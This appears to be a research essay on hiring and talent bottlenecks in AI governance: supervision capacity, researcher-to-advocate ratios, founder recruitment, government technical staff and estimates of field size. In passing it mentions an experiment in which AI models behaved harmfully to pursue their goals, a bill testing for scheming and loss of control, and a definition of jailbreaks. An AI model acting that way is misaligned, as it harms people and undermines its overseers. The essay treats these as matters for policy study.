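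Ryan Kidd said that MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, had offered support to seven mentors in AI governance and strategy that summer. Two joined, of whom one took three trainees and the other took none.

*Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, 2023) reports on interviews with people who were hiring at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies, and with two people about technical work. All the employers wanted people for "policy development", which means working out in detail what a government or company should do. A finished proposal would set out which office should act, the legal authority it should use, the technical content of the rule and what might go wrong. Its writer has to judge whether the policy would do good overall and know how the institution really works, and Clarke thought few people could do both.

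GovAI wanted researchers who could run their own agenda with little supervision. Rethink Priorities wanted people for four areas, including computing power and China. It had only recently hired a research manager, and not having one had limited its growth. Think tanks needed people who could write a memo quickly when an opportunity to influence policy arose. AI companies also wanted staff who could build agreement among their colleagues.

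Clarke found that the problem Flynn described persisted in technical work. Employers could give some questions to outside engineers, but others needed someone who could clarify the question while answering it. One of these was how well developers will be able to train AI across many small computing clusters instead of one large one.

The employers complained that some junior researchers knew too little about how governments make policy, wrote poorly or had trouble breaking down a complex question. Juniors could also spend too much effort learning who was doing what in the field. Clarke considered writing relatively easy to improve, so some of what these juniors lacked may not take many years to acquire.

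The evidence for this view is thin. Clarke describes the sample only as "a small number" of people and does not say how many of them asked for each skill. The interviewees did not necessarily endorse the lists of skills, and they described people they would like to hire rather than actual vacancies. Most employers in any field would prefer someone who already knows the work and needs little supervision, so that preference alone does not show a shortage. A count of senior posts that had stayed empty for a year would be better evidence.

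The people cited here also knew each other. Garfinkel and Muehlhauser commented on Flynn's draft, and Garfinkel advised Clarke on the interviews. Still, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) found no more comprehensive public account of governance hiring three years later. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 people across AI safety in late 2025 and also found too few senior people to supervise juniors, though most of the interviews concerned technical work.

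### A model of supervision

The argument about supervision is easier to examine with numbers:

yearly intake = supervisors × trainees per supervisor × share of trainees who stay.

If the field had 50 supervisors, each trained two people a year, and 30% of trainees stayed, it would gain 50 × 2 × 0.3 = 30 new researchers a year. Raising the number of applicants from 1,000 to 5,000 would not change that total unless the larger pool let supervisors choose trainees who were more likely to stay.

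All three inputs are invented, and the 100 trainees a year they imply may be an underestimate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that the number of people finishing governance and policy fellowships each year is in the mid-hundreds. But the number of supervisors should include only people willing to supervise, who can be far fewer than those able to. The seven mentors whom MATS approached in 2023 ended up with three trainees between them, which would mean about one lasting researcher if 30% of trainees stay.

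New researchers cannot supervise others straight away. Let S(t) be the number of supervisors in year t, and let L be the number of years between entering the field and starting to supervise. Each supervisor produces 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 new researchers a year. Assume that half of them eventually become supervisors and that no supervisor leaves. Then

S(t) = S(t − 1) + 0.3 × S(t − L).

The field starts with 50 supervisors and nobody already in training.

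| Years before a new researcher supervises | Supervisors in year 10 | Intake in year 10 | Total intake over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 318 | 1,279 |
| 2 | 294 | 176 | 805 |
| 5 | 125 | 75 | 435 |
| 8 | 80 | 48 | 327 |

With a five-year delay, the intake stays at 30 for the first five years, however much money or enthusiasm there is for training. In the long run, the number of supervisors grows by about 16% a year, compared with 30% with a one-year delay. If 10% of supervisors leave each year, perhaps for jobs in government or AI companies, growth with the five-year delay falls to about 10%.

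The 435 entrants in the five-year case come to 8.7 for each of the original 50 supervisors, including people trained by their trainees. So an experienced person who joins at the start and supervises adds almost nine researchers over the decade, on top of their own work. A beginner who takes one of the 100 training places adds nobody if an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken the place. The logarithmic model leaves out this difference because it treats both as one more person.

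Supervising trainees also takes up the time of the field's most experienced people. If each trainee needs a tenth of a supervisor's time, 100 trainees take up the equivalent of ten full-time supervisors.

Organisations can avoid some of the delay by having each supervisor oversee more trainees. MATS employs research managers, who help trainees and their mentors keep projects on schedule. According to a MATS job advertisement, *Senior Research Manager*, a team leader starts with three or four of these managers, and each team supports roughly 20 to 64 trainees. Marcel D, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, proposed a pilot that might eventually let less than one full-time experienced researcher oversee more than 15 interns and entry-level researchers.

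If each of the 50 supervisors could train four people instead of two, the intake would immediately double from 30 to 60. But if only 15% of the trainees stayed because they got less attention, the intake would still be 30. Teichman warns in his report that mentoring gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors.

Adding supervisors does not help if there are no jobs afterwards. If employers create only 20 junior posts a year, only 20 of the 100 trainees can stay, and doubling the number of supervisors would only double the number of people competing for those posts. Wildeford's complaint about permanent jobs therefore needs a different remedy from Kidd's difficulty in finding mentors, namely money for salaries and managers who can run larger organisations. Junior posts still looked scarce in June 2026, when *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) classed only 6% of 69 open roles at eight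 AI safety organisations as accessible to people early in their careers.

### Routes around existing groups

The model leaves out people who enter without a supervisor from the field. When Dafoe founded GovAI, there was almost nobody to learn AI governance from, but Dafoe already had research experience as a political scientist. A professor or former official who changes subject might be ready to supervise within a year or two, as in the top two rows of the table. The field can therefore gain experienced people much faster by recruiting them from elsewhere than by waiting for its own trainees.

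Beginners can also find supervisors outside the field. The Horizon Fellowship places people in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks for one or two years and pays most of them $113,000 a year. Many of the fellows' managers are officials and congressional staff, whom the model does not count. Wildeford recommended the fellowship in *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* (2025) and mentioned its 100% placement rate, but that rate covers placement in the fellowship itself. Much of the work is policymaking, so the scheme may do more for governments than for research.

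Newcomers need the fewest resources when they work alone. Will Aldred, who had taught an online course in AI governance, guessed in reply to Stein-Perlman that the published reading list provided about 90% of the course's value. Flynn likewise encouraged people to pick a vague question and try to make progress on it alone. Reading is a good way to learn what the AI Act requires, but not how officials reach decisions, which Teichman's interviewees thought people had to learn through mentoring and internships in government. A group of only beginners also has nobody to notice when its work is wrong.

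### Whether laws have made the questions clearer

Many questions that were too open-ended to assign in 2017 are now specific enough. Flynn could not say then whether governments should want a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reported that the office, which helps enforce the AI Act, had well over 100 responsibilities, from checking companies' compliance to imposing fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. These duties raise questions such as what auditors should be able to inspect and how large a fine would deter a very rich company. A law graduate can compare two countries' reporting rules without any theory of how AI will develop.

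This is a good answer to Flynn's claim that most people had to wait, but a weaker one to Muehlhauser. Researchers can work out how to enforce a computing threshold without learning whether it makes a catastrophe less likely, and a funder who cares about catastrophe needs to know that before paying for much more of the work.

Even with clearer questions, the field needs experienced people. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told *Transformer* that setting thresholds and audit rules takes people who know how developers train and deploy models. Someone who understands those details also has to check beginners' answers.

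### Low pay and strict hiring

Employers sometimes report a shortage when they are offering too little. In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Recently advertised jobs there paid $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Only EU citizens could apply. Hiring took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs in the meantime.

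Britain's AI Security Institute could pay more than typical civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It had about 250 staff by August 2025. The comparison suggests that the EU office's own rules caused part of its shortage, but the British institute also started a year earlier, had more than twice the initial funding and had no law to enforce. According to Transformer, at least two people left the EU office for the British institute in 2025, which did not increase the number of experts in Europe as a whole. Better pay increases the total only if it attracts people from other work or keeps them in the field, but attracting or keeping experienced people can be much faster than training new ones.

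Organisations may also be too strict in hiring. They have some reason for caution, since a bad hire takes up supervision that a better one could have had. But an employer who cannot predict performance well will reject many people who would have done good work. Marcel D had done at least four unpaid internships with little relevance to AI governance, and would have gladly taken one in the field with almost no mentoring. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* also blames the job market, not the candidates, when skilled people cannot find AI safety roles.

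*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that at least a few governance and policy fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications. A lack of supervisors cannot explain these empty places, so the finding is hard to reconcile with the supervision model. Either the applicants were not good enough or the programmes set the bar too high. Tracking how many rejected applicants did good work elsewhere would show which.

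## The view that advocates, founders and technical staff are needed more than researchers

Training more researchers, or finding people to supervise them, helps only if the field needs more research. Some advocates think it already has policy proposals that nobody is promoting. Some funders have money for organisations that nobody has offered to start. Some computer scientists think governments are writing rules without the tools or staff to enforce them.

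### How many researchers there are for each advocate

In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The head of the French think tank CeSIA relies on this estimate in a 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, and would prefer one advocate for each researcher, or perhaps even three.

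The Center used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. It counted anyone with a title such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and people in communications or government relations as advocates. It divided managers and support staff by what their organisation did. It left out government employees, technical safety researchers, groups that mainly recruit or raise funds, and professors with no link to a policy or research institute.

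Job titles are a rough guide to what people do. A policy analyst who spends half the week briefing congressional staff, for example, counts as a researcher. To allow for this, the Center assumed that 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective as professional advocates. That gives the equivalent of about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to 1. If the researchers spent three-tenths of their time on advocacy, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 to 1.

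The Center also left out its own ten staff, because it expected to run out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. Adding British researchers whose work applies to American policy would have raised it. The Center did not publish its list of names, so outsiders cannot easily check how it classified people. It also had an interest in the result, since most of the field's large donors had refused to fund it. Researchers probably outnumbered advocates in 2025, but the exact ratio is very uncertain.

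It may also have fallen since. The Pro-Human AI Coalition now has more than 50 member organisations, though some do research or philanthropy. Political action committees also campaign on AI in American elections.

### What one more advocate would add

The Center's main argument is that research changes policy only through people who promote it. A paper on where to set a computing threshold affects policy only if somebody has drafted a bill that includes one, an advocate is promoting the bill and legislators are listening. A small improvement to a proposal is worth much more when a thousand people are promoting it than when a few dozen are.

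Suppose there are R researchers and A advocates, and the value of their combined work is proportional to R^a × A^b. Here a is roughly the percentage gain from having 1% more researchers, and b is the gain from having 1% more advocates. One more advocate is then worth

(b/A) ÷ (a/R) = (b/a) × (R/A)

times as much as one more researcher. The table applies this to the Center's estimate of about 258 people.

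| Importance of research relative to advocacy (a/b) | Best split of 258 people (researchers : advocates) | Value of one more advocate, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 65 : 194 | 10.9 |
| Equal | 129 : 129 | 3.6 |
| Three times | 194 : 65 | 1.2 |
| Five times | 215 : 43 | 0.7 |

The headcount alone cannot show that advocates are needed more than researchers. Someone who thinks research matters five times as much as advocacy should want more researchers even at 3.6 researchers per advocate. Three advocates per researcher would be right only if advocacy mattered three times as much as research.

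Moving people between the two jobs also has diminishing returns, since the first few people to move add the most. If research and advocacy matter equally, and doubling both groups doubles the value of their work, moving 73 researchers into advocacy would raise the total value by about 22%. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the figure of 3.6 suggests.

Not every researcher would make a good advocate. If research and advocacy are equally important, a typical researcher should switch to advocacy when they would be at least 28% as good at it as a typical advocate. *Best practices already exist*, a contribution to the discussion of the CeSIA essay, argues that advocacy takes less skill than people assume. The Center thought almost the opposite about the best advocates. In its experience, they enjoy meeting strangers and read people quickly, while research attracts people who like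 working alone.

### Whether advocates change minds

Few politicians talk about the risks that concern these groups. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. About 7% raised concerns related to loss of control, and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or anything similar. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society groups.

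These figures show that many people are left to persuade, but not that advocates can persuade them. The essay's best example of advocates doing so is from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of several parties to sign a statement about superintelligence. Parliamentary hearings on the subject followed. The essay also cites an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates must return to the same officials many times. But if each conversation has so little effect, one more advocate may not achieve much either.

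Events may raise political awareness of these risks more than advocates' conversations with officials do. The number of members of Congress discussing the risks has doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023, and some of that growth would have happened without advocates. CeSIA's head grants that Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at finding security flaws, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil society groups combined. Most officials he met afterwards still did not connect Mythos with loss of control. He thinks officials will recognise a warning only if advocates have explained the danger beforehand.

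Advocates can also succeed in passing a bad law. The policy writer Dean Ball worries that acting too early will lock in the wrong rules. CeSIA's head replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, the danger of doing nothing is far greater. That is a good reply for people who accept the estimate, but someone who puts the chance at 1% has much more reason to wait for research on which rules would help, especially since, as Muehlhauser points out, a policy can do harm as well as good.

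A think tank that takes up advocacy may also lose access. CeSIA is invited to some technical and diplomatic meetings because officials see it as a serious organisation rather than a campaign. Its head suggests that separate groups should do research and advocacy, which would mean hiring advocates at new or existing campaign groups rather than turning every research group into a campaign group.

### Why funders want founders

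GovAI and Coefficient Giving are both trying to recruit people to start organisations. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) advertises a one-year salaried post for someone who wants to launch a project in AI governance and safety. The salary is typically £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington, and partner funders provide about $150,000 in seed money. GovAI also offers advice and introductions to funders and possible co-founders. It takes no stake in the new organisation and accepts that some people will decide not to launch anything.

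GovAI's reason is that there are too few organisations to do all the important work, while more money is available for ambitious projects than ever before. It would like someone to found a group that quickly writes "proto-standards", which are detailed recommendations on questions such as how hard it should be to get around a model's safeguards. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, and governments could draw on them when making rules. GovAI also suggests an organisation that would use AI and public data to find illicit procurement networks and treaty violations. Both organisations would need researchers as well as a founder.

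Coefficient Giving launched a larger scheme in September 2026. Its *Project Tailwind* notes that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. It argues that "institutions need founders" and offers a bounty for successful referrals. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Larger grants can exceed $200 million.

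Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues for hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and donors may soon bring much more money into the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so groups that start now will be better able to use that money.

The evidence that founders are scarce comes mainly from the applications that funders receive. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient Giving's governance team reports that most activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders get no promising applications for them. The gaps include incident reporting, technology for verifying treaties, and policy work in countries that the field has neglected. Coefficient Giving sometimes designs a project itself and then looks for someone to run it. This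 takes far more staff time than answering applications, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes a shortage of people to do this work.

However, "promising" depends on the funder's standards, and an applicant whom Coefficient Giving turned down might blame the same gap on a lack of money. Tailwind also covers AI safety in general, and most of the backgrounds it asks for are in engineering, machine learning, auditing or running organisations. It is therefore better evidence about the shortage of people who can start a technical organisation than about whether there are too many policy researchers.

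Still, founders can create posts, which most job applicants cannot. GovAI spent roughly $300,000 per full-time employee in 2025. At that rate, a Tailwind launch grant would pay for between 4 people (at $2 million over 18 months) and 22 people (at $20 million over three years). Founders should be able to find people to hire, since GovAI turns away nearly all applicants to its fellowship. Even if only one in four new organisations lasted, a founder who could employ ten people would add 2.5 lasting posts on average.

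A new organisation adds less if it takes its staff from existing ones. A senior researcher who leaves a think tank to start another may leave several juniors without a supervisor. Founders from outside the field avoid part of this loss, and Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in people who now work at leading AI companies. It also advises potential founders to talk to the people already working on a problem, because a new team at an existing organisation is sometimes better.

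### Technical staff in governments

Even if founders set up testing companies, governments still need people who understand the results. Reuel and colleagues argued in 2024 that governing institutions needed more technical expertise to decide which risks deserve attention, turn broad aims into precise rules, and check that developers comply.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". An official enforcing this rule has to know which methods those are and whether a developer used them properly. Reuel and colleagues cite a review that found no tests for a wide range of risks. It was also unclear how well the existing tests measured what they were supposed to.

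Privacy rules raised similar problems. American and Chinese documents called for developers to protect personal data, but attackers could extract it from language models with carefully chosen prompts, and nobody had a robust defence. Reuel and colleagues warned that badly designed rules could burden researchers and favour the largest companies without making AI safer. They did not want engineers to make the decisions alone, since choices about AI also involve law, politics and values.

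The EU AI Office's vacancies suggest that the shortage has continued. In 2026 GovAI expected governments around the world to need "substantially more AI expertise". It wanted someone to found a scheme to place experts in government bodies in Britain, the EU, Taiwan and South Korea. CeSIA's head has met people in charge of AI in a government who did not know what a jailbreak is (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards).

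These reports mostly come from people who want governments to hire more experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has higher pay and looser nationality rules, is stronger evidence that a government can fill many of these posts if it changes its terms.

A greater need for advocates, founders and technical staff does not mean that the field has too many policy researchers. Few people are equally suited to testing models for a regulator and writing about liability law. A machine-learning engineer may do much more good in a government post than in a think tank, but that does little to help a law graduate decide what to do next.

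### Why advocates still need research

Advocates need something specific to ask for. In its call for governance projects, Coefficient Giving noted that policies that seemed valuable typically needed more development and debate before policymakers could implement them. GovAI calls the lack of proto-standards "a significant blocker to progress in AI governance".

New bills and laws add to this demand. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would make developers test advanced models for scheming and loss of control before release, and penalize those who don't. Somebody has to decide which tests to require, what result should stop a release and who should check the tests. The legislators at Canada's hearings need witnesses who can answer the same questions. In Europe, the AI Office gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and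 it has to decide what to demand of companies first.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* agrees with much of this. Its author wants more research on turning political support into requirements, on which arguments persuade officials, and on whether advocates' demands might do harm. He shows officials an experiment in which AI models behaved harmfully to pursue their goals, and considers it the best demonstration of the danger. An advocate with only general warnings would probably be less convincing.

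One reader of the Center for AI Policy's argument made a similar point about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the American vice president read. The reader pointed out that most of the work behind it was research, which gave it credibility. The Center replied that the main report was advocacy, since it told a vivid story with a clear lesson and kept the supporting research on separate pages. The two accounts are compatible, because the researchers' years of study helped them answer hard questions and the story got busy people to read the report. Counting the whole team as only researchers or only advocates would therefore leave out part of their work.

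### Ideas that were ready but had no one to promote them

The case for advocates would be strongest if many finished proposals had failed only because nobody took them to a decision-maker. The Center listed eleven policies that it thought the field had left undeveloped or unpromoted. For example, GovAI proposed in 2020 that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extremely large profits with the rest of humanity. The Center knew of nobody who had drafted the charter clause a company would need, or asked a company to adopt it.

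But most of the policies on the list were not ready. The proposal to make developers buy insurance lacked a minimum amount of cover and a list of the harms to be covered. The proposal to monitor AI chips lacked estimates of what the necessary features would cost. An actuary or an engineer would have to supply those details before an advocate could make much use of the proposals. The list is therefore better evidence of a shortage of people who can work out policies in detail, and Clarke's employers also wanted such people in 2023.

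One reader thought only three or four of the eleven were clearly good, and argued that a healthy field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because some will prove harmful or impractical. The Center objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on thinking up policies as on drafting them, though it did not mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts.

Company safety practices are a better example of existing knowledge that goes unused. CeSIA's head cites ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The best company scored 35%, and a company that adopted all of its rivals' good practices would score 59%. Pressure on companies could close that 24-point gap without new research. The remaining 41 points would require practices that no company had yet adopted, and researchers may still have to develop some of them.

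DNA synthesis is a harder case for the view that advocates are needed more than researchers. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and experts have long wanted governments to require this. The American government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening, but it was still not mandatory in mid-2026. The proposal had a clear purpose and people promoting it, so a few more advocates might not have been enough to make screening mandatory.

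A fairer test would follow every proposal published in a given year and record why the unsuccessful ones failed. A finished bill that nobody showed to a legislator would suggest that the field needs more advocates. If legislators asked for a cost estimate and nobody could provide one, that would suggest a need for researchers. A proposal might also become law and then fail because the regulator had no technical staff who could run the tests, or it might have funding but no founder to lead the work.

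Advocacy groups could also choose at random which legislators to visit first, then compare what visited and unvisited legislators said and which bills they sponsored over the following year. If 20 of 100 visited legislators publicly discussed loss of control, against 7 of 100 unvisited ones, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Legislators talk to one another, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of the visits.

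## How many people work on AI governance

Nobody has taken a census of AI governance researchers. The calculations above used 100 full-time equivalents (FTE) for 2022 and 489 for 2025. Both figures come from Stephen McAleese, who has twice tried to count everyone working on AI safety. McAleese's totals include many people outside governance research and omit many governance researchers. The field has anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand people, depending on who is counted.

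### The 2022 count

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists organisations that worked on reducing existential risk from AI and estimates how many full-time researchers each one had. It counts anyone working on the problem as a researcher. Its non-technical category covers governance, policy and "meta-level" work, such as the count itself. McAleese considered web pages listing an organisation's researchers the most reliable source, followed by answers from staff, counts of published authors and LinkedIn, in that order.

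The non-technical list had twelve named organisations and a row for everyone else. McAleese estimated that GovAI, CSET, OpenAI and DeepMind had ten people each. The total was 86, which McAleese rounded up to 100. The low estimates for all the organisations add up to 41 and the high ones to 203, but the true total would be near either figure only if almost all of McAleese's estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 70 to 130. The errors probably weren't independent, because a stricter definition of safety work would lower most of the estimates together.

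One commenter applied a stricter definition and got about 55. The commenter thought CSET had well under ten researchers focused on safety, and that the Future of Life Institute and two Cambridge University centres had only a few each. McAleese lowered several estimates in response but left CSET at ten. CSET seemed to have a core group of about five researchers and 20 to 30 others, and about half of its 20 or more publications that year concerned AI governance.

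At the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours reached a similar total by combining three methods. According to *New 80,000 Hours estimate*, around 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, and about a quarter of them did governance research or advocacy. The three methods gave average estimates of 151, 100 and 81 FTEs for governance and strategy, with a geometric mean of 107. The lowest was a lightly revised version of McAleese's count, so the two totals agree partly because they share data.

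### The 2025 count

McAleese counted again in September 2025. The table in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs, although a revised summary gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. McAleese found the organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then made an "intuitive guess" at each figure from their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

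People who knew the organisations corrected some of McAleese's guesses. Two corrections raised figures in a separate list of technical groups, which McAleese had compiled using the same method. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, estimated that it had about 18 technical FTEs, not ten, and another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The main correction to the governance list was downward. McAleese had given 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The rest covered a broad range of ethics, humanities and other governance topics.

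McAleese also counted Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" and found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose their own tags, so some of the increase may come from people who relabelled their existing work once governments began to regulate AI. The tag doesn't show how much time someone spends on the subject or whether they study catastrophic risks.

The 2022 profiles are more useful as a check on the list of organisations. McAleese found about eight people among the 45 who did not work at an organisation already on the list, so the list covered roughly 82% of them. If it covered the same share of researchers without profiles, the 76 FTEs at named organisations would imply a total of

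76 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 93.

That is close to McAleese's rounded figure of 100. The true total could be higher, because people who used the tag in 2022 were probably more likely than others to work at a well-known group. McAleese did not report the same check for the 300 profiles in 2025. If 100 of those people worked at places not on the list, the list would cover only two-thirds of them, and the total would need to rise by half.

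### How much of the growth was real

At face value, the field grew almost fivefold in three years. Part of that growth came from a longer list.

Twelve organisations appear by name in both counts, with 76 FTEs in 2022 and 166 in 2025. Another 13, with 128 FTEs in 2025, already existed in 2022, but McAleese did not name them in the first count. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which study many effects of AI besides catastrophic risk. The other 20, with 195 FTEs, date from 2023 or later.

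If the 13 omitted organisations were half their present size in 2022, the first count should have been about 150, and the field grew a little more than threefold. Under the logarithmic model, a new researcher in 2025 would then have been worth about 30% as much as one in 2022, instead of 20%.

Even at the twelve organisations in both counts, some of the growth reflects a change in what McAleese counted. The figure for GovAI rose from 10 to 40, but the later figure matches its entire full-time staff, including recruiters and office managers. GovAI says its research team has 17 people, up from 11 a year earlier. The figure for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 to 25, but a guess by one of its staff implies about 6. With those two corrections, the twelve organisations grew from 76 FTEs to 124, about 60% in three years. Established groups grew fairly slowly, and new organisations account for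 much of the increase since 2022.

### A recount of the researchers

McAleese put each organisation in a category, which makes it possible to remove the ones that mainly do something other than independent research.

| Removed from the 2025 count | FTEs removed | FTEs left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 489 |
| Government offices in Britain, the EU and the United States | 85 | 404 |
| Nine groups labelled as advocacy | 79 | 325 |
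| A watchdog and a group that supports whistleblowers | 6 | 319 |
| Open Philanthropy, a funder | 15 | 304 |
| Teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 20 | 284 |
| Three-quarters of the Leverhulme Centre | 19 | 265 |

The remaining 265 FTEs are at 28 organisations, and GovAI is the largest. The person who suggested the discount for the Leverhulme Centre expected a similar one to apply to other broad groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the FTEs at the Ada Lovelace and AI Now institutes would lower the total to about 240.

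Many of these people are not researchers. If the other organisations had the same share of researchers as GovAI, 17 in 40, the 265 FTEs would include about 113 researchers. That estimate is probably too low, because GovAI employs people to run a large fellowship and McAleese had already left most of CSET's staff out of the count. GovAI also took on 11 research scholars in 2025, and if they are not among the 17, its share of researchers is much higher.

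Some of the exclusions are also debatable. Company governance teams do research, and adding them back raises the total from 265 to 285. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team and the group behind *AI 2027* are on the advocacy list, though both do research. But McAleese labelled Encode AI a governance group, even though it campaigns for legislation.

The government offices affect the count more. McAleese's governance and technical lists together include only 75 of the roughly 250 staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 of the more than 125 at the EU AI Office. Counting everyone at both offices would add about 250 people, more than the combined staff of all but a few of the research groups. Most of these people test models, enforce rules or keep the offices running.

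An estimate of 150 to 250 full-time researchers at the independent groups on McAleese's list therefore seems reasonable, but it does not cover the whole field.

### Researchers missing from the list

The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI who corrected its entry also objected more generally that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. Many academics do similar work without using the label, and the commenter thought the count had probably missed more people than it had wrongly included. McAleese agreed that it covered only people at self-described AI safety organisations, and used it as a proxy for the size of the field.

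The commenter was most familiar with this in technical research, but governance scholars are at least as easy to miss. A law professor who studies liability for AI accidents usually works in a law faculty rather than an institute with "AI" in its name. Another reader mentioned a very large social science literature on governing AI, and a third thought dozens of organisations doing at least some AI safety work were missing.

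The governance list also covers China poorly. It includes four organisations that work mainly there, with a total of 35 FTEs, or 7% of the list's total. Chinese universities, ministries and state research institutes may employ many more people who study AI rules, but they are hard to find with an English-language search. The Center for Human-Compatible AI member noticed that the technical list was missing several Chinese groups, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety.

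The company figures also look out of date. McAleese put OpenAI and DeepMind at ten governance staff each in both counts, despite having low confidence in those numbers in 2022 and giving a range of 1 to 20 for each company. The governance list includes no one from Anthropic or xAI. If each had ten governance staff, the total would rise by 20.

The Center for AI Policy, using different rules, estimated that there were 202.5 researchers in the United States alone. CSET, Epoch AI and the AI Now Institute, three of the largest American research groups on McAleese's list, have 55 FTEs between them. Even if the Center overcounted by relying on job titles, the difference is large enough to suggest that McAleese missed many people at American think tanks.

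One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016. By 2025 McAleese had raised that estimate to over 100. If McAleese keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the current count is probably also too low, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Applying that factor to the governance list would give 730 to 980 FTEs.

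McAleese also attributed the revision to a change in the model. In the earlier model, each organisation grew steadily from the year it began, whereas in the later one it had always been its 2025 size. This change would raise the figures for 2016 even if McAleese had not missed anybody. The revision is therefore weak evidence for any particular correction, although it is reasonable to think the 2025 list is incomplete.

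### What has changed since 2025

No comparable public count exists for 2026. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events), but they remain unpublished. Todd was confident that the number of people working on misalignment (the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend) is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands.

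People still use McAleese's figures. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) cites them for its claim that more than a thousand people worked full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI by 2025. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number at about 1,000 for alignment and control alone, and at only tens of people for many other AI risks. Someone who studies how to stop a government from using AI to seize power might be counted among those tens of people, though McAleese would count them among several hundred governance staff.

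McAleese estimated that non-technical organisations and their staff had grown by about 30% a year. At that rate, the 489 FTEs of September 2025 would have become about 680 by December 2026. Comparing the two counts directly gives growth of about 70% a year, which would mean about 950 FTEs. But much of that increase came from the later count's longer list, so 680 is the better guess.

Figures for BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about AI safety, suggest that the field is larger than McAleese's count of about 1,100 FTEs in technical and non-technical work together. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. If both counts were right and used the same definition, about nine in ten people in the field would have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe because BlueDot began only in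 2021.

If a third of the field had taken a BlueDot course, the field would have about 3,000 people. With the same split as in McAleese's count, about 1,300 of them would do non-technical work. BlueDot may count jobs that McAleese would not, such as a security role at an ordinary technology company, and it has a reason to prefer a generous definition. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to treat 1,100 as close to a complete total.

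### Scholars in law, ethics and the social sciences

The best argument that AI governance is already a large field is the number of academic publications. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science, a large database of academic publications. The search, run on 11 October 2024 with no limit on the year of publication, found more than 220,000 results for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", of which about 6,000 also included "governance" or "regulation".

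Some of the six thousand publications are not about AI governance. The search terms would also match a paper that uses AI to study how cells regulate their genes, for example. This may partly explain why the count is so high for a field that supposedly has a few hundred researchers.

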